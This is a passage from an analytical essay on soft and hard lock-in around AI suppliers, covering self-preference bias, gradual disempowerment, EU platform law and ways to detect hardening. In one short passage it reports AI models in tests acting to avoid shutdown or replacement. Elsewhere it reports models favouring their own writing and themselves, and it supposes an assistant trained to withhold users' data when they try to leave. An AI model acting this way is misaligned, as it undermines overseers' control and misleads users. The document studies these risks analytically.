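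Models may favor their own writing in particular. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5 percent of the time. Models trained to recognize their own writing better also preferred it more strongly. Jiannan Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that applicants who wrote their résumés with the model that screened them were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote theirs themselves.

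The effect of a modest bias can compound if an offer has to pass several AI systems. An offer that wins half of its comparisons has a 3 percent chance of winning five in a row. If bias reduces its chance in each comparison to 30 percent, its chance of winning all five falls to 0.24 percent, about a thirteenth of what it was.

This is a bias towards a style of text, and it doesn't show that models have any interest in keeping out people or rival systems. It may be fixable, since Xu and colleagues more than halved it with simple changes. For now, its main effect would be to push people to use AI to write for other AI, which is soft lock-in. That lock-in would harden if people could get jobs or loans only through such systems and nobody could overrule the systems' decisions.

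In some controlled tests, AI models have also acted to avoid being shut down or replaced, though mostly in artificial situations.

Users may resist a model's replacement even if the model does nothing to prevent it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or partner. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, despite more protests, after reporting that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

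Nobody had planned this resistance, although OpenAI had trained its models partly on users' approval, which may have made people more likely to become attached to them. Users' attachment delayed GPT-4o's removal by about six months. They had some leverage through their subscriptions, but they couldn't run the model themselves because OpenAI owned it and had never published it. A larger group of attached users might have kept it available for much longer. *Why do we need social singularity?* cites a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with home robots that couldn't speak, so people who grow up with AI companions may be harder to separate from them.

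### If institutions no longer need people

The routes so far concern who controls a particular supplier or system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader danger. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI does these things better and more cheaply, institutions can keep running while responding less to what people want. This requires neither a scheming AI nor a company trying to exclude its rivals.

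In Emerson's terms, citizens have power over a government because it depends on them. In rich countries, taxes on people's earnings typically provide about half of government revenue. A month-long general strike that stopped all work would cost the government about 4 percent of its yearly revenue. If most revenue came from AI companies and taxes on earnings provided only 5 percent, the same strike would cost about 0.4 percent.

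Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A government with automated security forces might not face such refusals.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes would reinforce one another. Companies that used less human labor could spend their profits on political influence, and governments that relied on those companies for revenue would have reason to favor them. AI-generated culture could make the new arrangements seem normal. Anyone who held back would risk losing to competitors who didn't, so each step might make sense to those taking it even if most people disliked the result.

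Dependence on AI is soft at first, because people could in principle stop delegating decisions to it. It hardens when institutions no longer need people and can prevent them from taking those decisions back. Whoever controls the institutions might then use each period of security to prepare a longer one, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity".

The usual historical comparison is with countries that depend on oil revenue. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states have little incentive to look after their citizens, and proposes taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so. But the paper exaggerates when it describes most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Both governments have spent heavily on public services and jobs while giving citizens little political power. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but remains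 a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. This suggests that government revenue that doesn't depend on workers doesn't automatically destroy responsive institutions, though it may help unresponsive ones survive.

The treatment of retired people is another reason for doubt. Governments need little work from them and no military service, yet often treat them generously because they vote. The likely reply is that elections survive partly because governments need work and military service from everyone else. Nobody has seen what would happen to voting rights in a country where almost the whole population was economically unnecessary.

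### Would people let this happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?*, by the philosopher Petr Jedlička, criticizes gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People also interpret what is happening to them and organize against it. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers displaced by AI may be better placed to resist because many are highly skilled. Some people may also react against systems that seem to limit their freedom, even as others grow attached to those systems.

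Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, because their institutions differ so much. This would make a single worldwide loss of influence less likely, and people in one region could learn from failures in another. The mere expectation of very powerful AI might provoke enough opposition to change how companies develop it, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

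This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth, unopposed decline, but resistance doesn't always succeed. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines spread. Hollywood writers, whom studios still needed, did better in 2023, when a strike of almost five months won them limits on the studios' use of AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, such strikes will become less effective as AI improves, so resistance has a better chance if it comes early. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that societies' past success in correcting themselves may not continue.

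Another objection is that people can hand over work without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may delegate a great deal and still be able to replace the systems or revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when they lose every realistic way to do either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. Patients do something like this when they trust a surgeon, but they rely on other doctors and courts to hold the surgeon to account. If AI systems did the work of the surgeon, the other doctors and the courts, and shared the same faults, this protection would be much weaker.

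### Open models and the supplier's need for customers

Open-weight models are AI models whose developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. A developer can stop releasing new versions but can't take back copies that others have already downloaded. These copies limit AI suppliers' leverage, because a supplier can't demand much more than its customers would lose by switching to the best open model.

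Open models limit AI companies' leverage less if the best models pull far ahead of them, or if customers can't get the chips and electricity to run them at scale. Leverage could then shift from companies that make models to those that supply computing power, or to governments that control it. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and China has responded by investing heavily in its own. Open models also do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, since a government can replace its workers with an open model as easily as with a commercial one.

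Suppliers also need their customers. AI companies have enormous computing bills, so a company that cut off many customers at once would soon be in financial trouble, and its remaining customers would start looking for alternatives. This dependence is probably the strongest limit at present on what suppliers can demand. It limits a very rich company less if most of its income comes from other businesses, and it protects large customers much better than small ones.

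A supplier's dependence on its customers could eventually disappear. A company whose AI systems could build its data centers, run its factories and do its research might need few outside customers, just as a government with the same systems might need few taxpayers. No company is close to this, but in Emerson's theory customers have no power over a supplier that needs nothing from them, even if their business was once valuable to it.

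## What signs would show soft lock-in hardening?

Hardening is easier to reverse while suppliers still need their customers and rivals are still in business, so noticing it early would help. A working test is whether people leave when a clearly better alternative appears. People will leave a soft lock-in if they are free to, but in a hard lock-in somebody stops them.

"Clearly better" has to mean better by more than the cost of switching. Suppose a business gets $1,000 of value a year from its AI assistant, leaving would cost $300, and the business plans only a year ahead. If it ignores a rival worth $1,200 a year, that isn't evidence of hardening. If it also ignores a rival worth $1,500, something beyond the $300 is keeping it with its supplier. The supplier may have raised the cost of leaving, but the business may also be waiting for its partners to move first. Such waiting can be enough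 to keep a convention in place for a very long time, even when there is a much better alternative.

The test must therefore also cover whether anyone raised the obstacles to protect the incumbent. If leaving gets harder only because users have built up more history with a product, the soft lock-in is getting stronger but isn't hardening.

A clearly better alternative may not appear for years, but until then people can watch four groups of signs: how hard it is to leave, how users respond to shocks, how the incumbent treats rivals, and who controls the rules. No single sign is reliable. Suppose 5 percent of dependent markets harden within a decade, and a sign appears in 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the others. A market with the sign has only a 17 percent chance of hardening. With three such signs, the chance rises to 77 percent if they are independent, though in practice they often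 won't be.

### Exit

An organization can measure its dependence on its main supplier by running a drill. For a week, it works without the supplier and records which tasks stop, how much the others slow down, and how long a replacement takes to set up. A first drill may go badly just because nobody has practiced, so the trend over several drills matters more than the first result. Few organizations would publish the results, but a regulator or insurer could collect them.

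What makes leaving expensive also matters. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents can do the work of moving to a new system, so lasting lock-in comes from history that users can't export and from other people who refuse to move. Suppose leaving costs $100,000, of which $80,000 is labor and $20,000 is lost history. If AI cuts the labor cost by 90 percent while the value of the history doubles, the total falls to $48,000, but the lost history, which is the more durable part, rises to $40,000. An office drill would not show how hard it may be to leave a personal assistant. The assistant's history may include intimate conversations, and *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving is then psychologically difficult too.

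Use of several suppliers is also a good sign, but surveys need to distinguish real reliance from curiosity. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) does this by asking which tasks people give to more than one assistant. People who rely on two assistants can still depend on a single company if both assistants run on its cloud.

The European Union's Data Act limits how long it can take to leave a cloud provider. The provider can require at most two months' notice and must then complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The provider must support the customer's exit plan and specify which data the customer can take. It must also disclose which of its services are very complex or costly to leave. Researchers could count these disclosures from year to year.

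The Act's ban on switching charges, due in January 2027, will leave some costs in place. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that proportionate penalties for ending a contract early are still lawful. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* that providers can also bill the real cost of transferring data between two clouds that a customer uses side by side. A customer who keeps a second supplier as insurance may therefore keep paying for transfers that would be free for a customer who left.

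Rijo's article covers draft guidance that the Dutch competition regulator published in October 2026. The guidance includes a 28-question contract checklist, which is probably the closest thing to a published list of lock-in indicators. But the checklist helps cloud providers check whether their contracts are lawful, and a lawful contract doesn't show that a customer could leave in practice.

### Response to shocks

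A price rise, an outage or a fall in quality gives people a reason to leave. If an incumbent once lost 8 percent of its customers after a 10 percent price rise and now loses 2 percent after a similar one, leaving has probably become harder. The smaller loss would not be a sign of hardening if the product had improved or its rivals had raised their prices too.

AI companies have the best data on how many users leave an assistant, but little reason to publish them. Surveys can help, but they need to be large. In March 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked a representative sample of 2,021 American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. If 5 percent of the sample used a particular assistant, that would be about 100 people. Even if the researchers interviewed all of them again, their estimate of the share who had left could easily be wrong by nine percentage points.

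An incumbent can also be fragile when few people leave it after a shock. If people stay mainly because others do, almost everyone may leave after a shock only slightly larger than one that moved almost no one.

### Conduct towards rivals

Conduct is the best evidence of hardening because it can show that someone is blocking alternatives. The main signs are exclusive contracts, withdrawn interfaces, penalties for leaving and purchases of challengers.

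Most large platforms remove some outside products every year, so researchers should compare how often rivals and other products lose access. Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 outside products, 20 of which compete with the owner's own. If the owner cuts off 6 of the 20 and 30 of the other 980, competing products are about ten times as likely to lose access as the others. The reason may be innocent, such as security or a shortage of computing power. Anthropic mentioned such a shortage when it restricted Windsurf.

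Outsiders can archive a platform's terms and log changes to its interfaces, but usually only a court or regulator can obtain private contracts. Even a complete record would miss threats the owner never had to carry out and companies that people decided not to found because they expected to be shut out.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) makes some of this conduct visible. It applies to very large platform companies that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". According to the Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), there are seven gatekeepers, and the public can see information about their planned acquisitions. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the seven. Lists of acquisitions also miss deals like Microsoft's with the AI start-up Inflection in 2024, in which Microsoft hired most of the staff and licensed the technology without buying the company. An acquisition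 can also be a false alarm if the start-up would otherwise have closed.

The DMA also requires gatekeepers to let rivals use certain features of their operating systems. In July 2026 the Commission told Google how to do this for AI services on Android, which about 60 percent of mobile users in Europe use. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features, including starting an assistant by voice, reading what is on the screen and carrying out tasks in other apps. Many had been available almost exclusively to Google's Gemini. Google must give rivals free and equal access by August 2027, but has an extra year to let several assistants listen for their own voice commands at once.

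If Google adds functions to these features, it must give them to rivals at the same time as to its own services. Regulators could therefore track how long rivals wait for each new function after Gemini gets it. A growing delay would be a sign of hardening, though a short delay wouldn't show that the rivals' version worked equally well.

A second decision requires Google to share anonymized search data from January 2027, and companies whose chatbots offer search can apply for it (European Commission, 2026, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*). Google is challenging both decisions in court and says sharing the data could put users' privacy at risk (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*).

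### Control over the rules

An incumbent may not need to exclude rivals itself if it can influence the rules they must follow. For five of the 11 Android features, Google may require rivals to meet privacy and security standards, and will take part in certifying them alongside independent organizations. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this restores discretion the Commission had ruled out. Some conditions are reasonable, since these features let an assistant act inside a user's apps. The Commission could publish how many applicants fail and why, but this would leave out developers who never applied.

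Journalists and researchers can study a company's influence through lobbying registers, officials' later jobs and the membership of standards committees. But large companies often send many experts to these committees because they know the technology, and the standards they write can make leaving easier. Anthropic, for example, developed the open protocol that most assistants use to connect to email and other services. Bendinelli (2025), in *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?*, explains that users could carry these connections from one assistant to another. A better sign of control is how often proposals to make leaving easier fail because the leading company opposes them, though influence that keeps anyone from making such proposals would leave no record.

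AI assistants could also affect how people judge the alternatives. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) put 207 questions to three assistants and found stable favorites. In at least half of the topics, all three included their favorite in their top five recommendations more than 80 percent of the time. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favored options associated with themselves, and still did so about 65 percent of the time after one attempt to reduce the bias.

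A consumer group could regularly ask each assistant which assistant is best for a given task. It would need to compare the answers with ratings from people who didn't know which assistant they were using, because an assistant that recommends itself may be the best. This audit would miss an assistant that described rivals fairly when asked but otherwise never mentioned them.

### Early-warning statistics

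Scientists who study lakes, climates and other systems with tipping points look for warning signs in how those systems fluctuate. *Unifying deterministic and stochastic ecological dynamics via a landscape-flux approach* (2021) explains that fluctuations grow larger and last longer as a system approaches a threshold, a pattern physicists call critical slowing down.

Something similar might happen before a competitive market tips towards one company. Let x be how far the leader's market share is above its usual level. A simple model is

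x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + noise

where φ, between 0 and 1, is the part of a temporary lead that remains after a month. The variance of x is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − φ². As φ approaches 1, leads last longer and the variance rises:

| φ | Time for half of a lead to fade | Variance, compared with the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 month | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 6.6 months | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 69 months | 50 times |

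At best, these statistics could indicate that a market is about to tip. Once one company dominates, hardening should make its share steadier, because it loses fewer users after each shock and regains them sooner. But *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) shows that fluctuations can also become smaller and shorter before a system changes. A steadier share could therefore mean either that the leader is more secure or that it is about to lose its dominance.

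Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) add in *Early warning signals* that slowing down and abrupt change can each occur without the other. Studying only systems that collapsed will also turn up many false warnings. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) explains that a stable system occasionally collapses because of an unlucky run of shocks in the same direction. That run raises the variance and makes each value resemble the one before, which looks like a warning even though the system had not become less stable before it collapsed.

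The method can fail even outside social data. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the method gave beekeepers no useful notice that a honey bee colony was about to collapse. Social data are often much scarcer than hive temperature readings. If the true value of φ is 0.8, four years of monthly market shares would typically narrow the estimate only to between about 0.63 and 0.97. A lead could then take anywhere from six weeks to almost two years to shrink by half.

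Deliberate decisions are an even bigger problem for detecting hardening. Facebook cut off Vine on the day Vine launched, so no trend in Vine's user numbers could have predicted the decision. Evidence of how incumbents treat their rivals therefore deserves much more weight than early-warning statistics.

### AI assistants in late 2026

Consumers can now switch assistants more easily than they could a year ago. In December 2025, according to Bendinelli, most chatbots let users export their data but none let them import it. In March 2026 Google began letting people import memories and whole chat histories into Gemini, as Sanglaji (2026) announced in *Make the switch*. The tools didn't support business accounts and weren't yet available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland.

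Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes how to move memories to Claude by asking ChatGPT to summarize what it has stored about the user, then pasting in the answer. This takes little work, but it relies on the old assistant to write a full summary. A supplier could make leaving harder by training its assistant to refuse the request or omit information, which would be a clear sign of hardening.

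European law gives consumers little protection against this so far. Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, thinks the Data Act's switching rules probably cover businesses that pay to run AI models through a cloud service. They probably don't cover ordinary chat apps, whose users pay for answers rather than computing power. The rules may change, since negotiators were still working on amendments in September (Supramundane Agency's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, 2026).

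The DMA would require an assistant to offer continuous, real-time transfer of users' data only if the Commission designated it. Bendinelli thinks ChatGPT probably has enough European users to qualify. In its April 2026 review, the Commission said it would consider whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants.

Many people already use more than one assistant. In a survey of 237 people, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that only 17.6 percent used a single one, though the sample was unusually interested in technology. Adding a second assistant often doesn't reduce use of the first. Apptopia (2026) compared how long people used an assistant each day in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a rival. In every pairing but one, they kept using the new app and spent more time in the old one than before. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude and then spent 13.5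 percent less time in ChatGPT.

Phones seem to influence which assistant people use. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 73 percent of users of dedicated AI platforms on Android use Gemini, compared with 49 percent on iPhones. People who already liked Google's services may have been more likely to choose Android, so the phone probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

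Consumers' dependence on any one assistant still looks soft, and many left ChatGPT within days in March. Signs of hardening are clearer in the phones and messaging apps through which assistants reach people. Google reserved phone features for Gemini, and Meta shut rivals out of WhatsApp until the EU intervened.

Several important readings are missing from the public evidence:

- How many users try a rival during an outage or after a price rise, and how many are still with it a month later.
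- How long an organization takes to replace AI agents that have worked there for years.
- How the same people divide their tasks between assistants from one year to the next.
- What exclusive terms AI companies have agreed with phone makers, cloud providers and large customers.
- How well people and organizations can work without any AI assistant.

The last of these matters because the others could all look healthy while people became unable to manage without AI. An employer could measure this by having a random group of staff work without AI for a week each year and comparing their results with earlier years. Many would do worse simply because AI is useful, so the employer should also check whether they could still do tasks that they or their predecessors once did without it.
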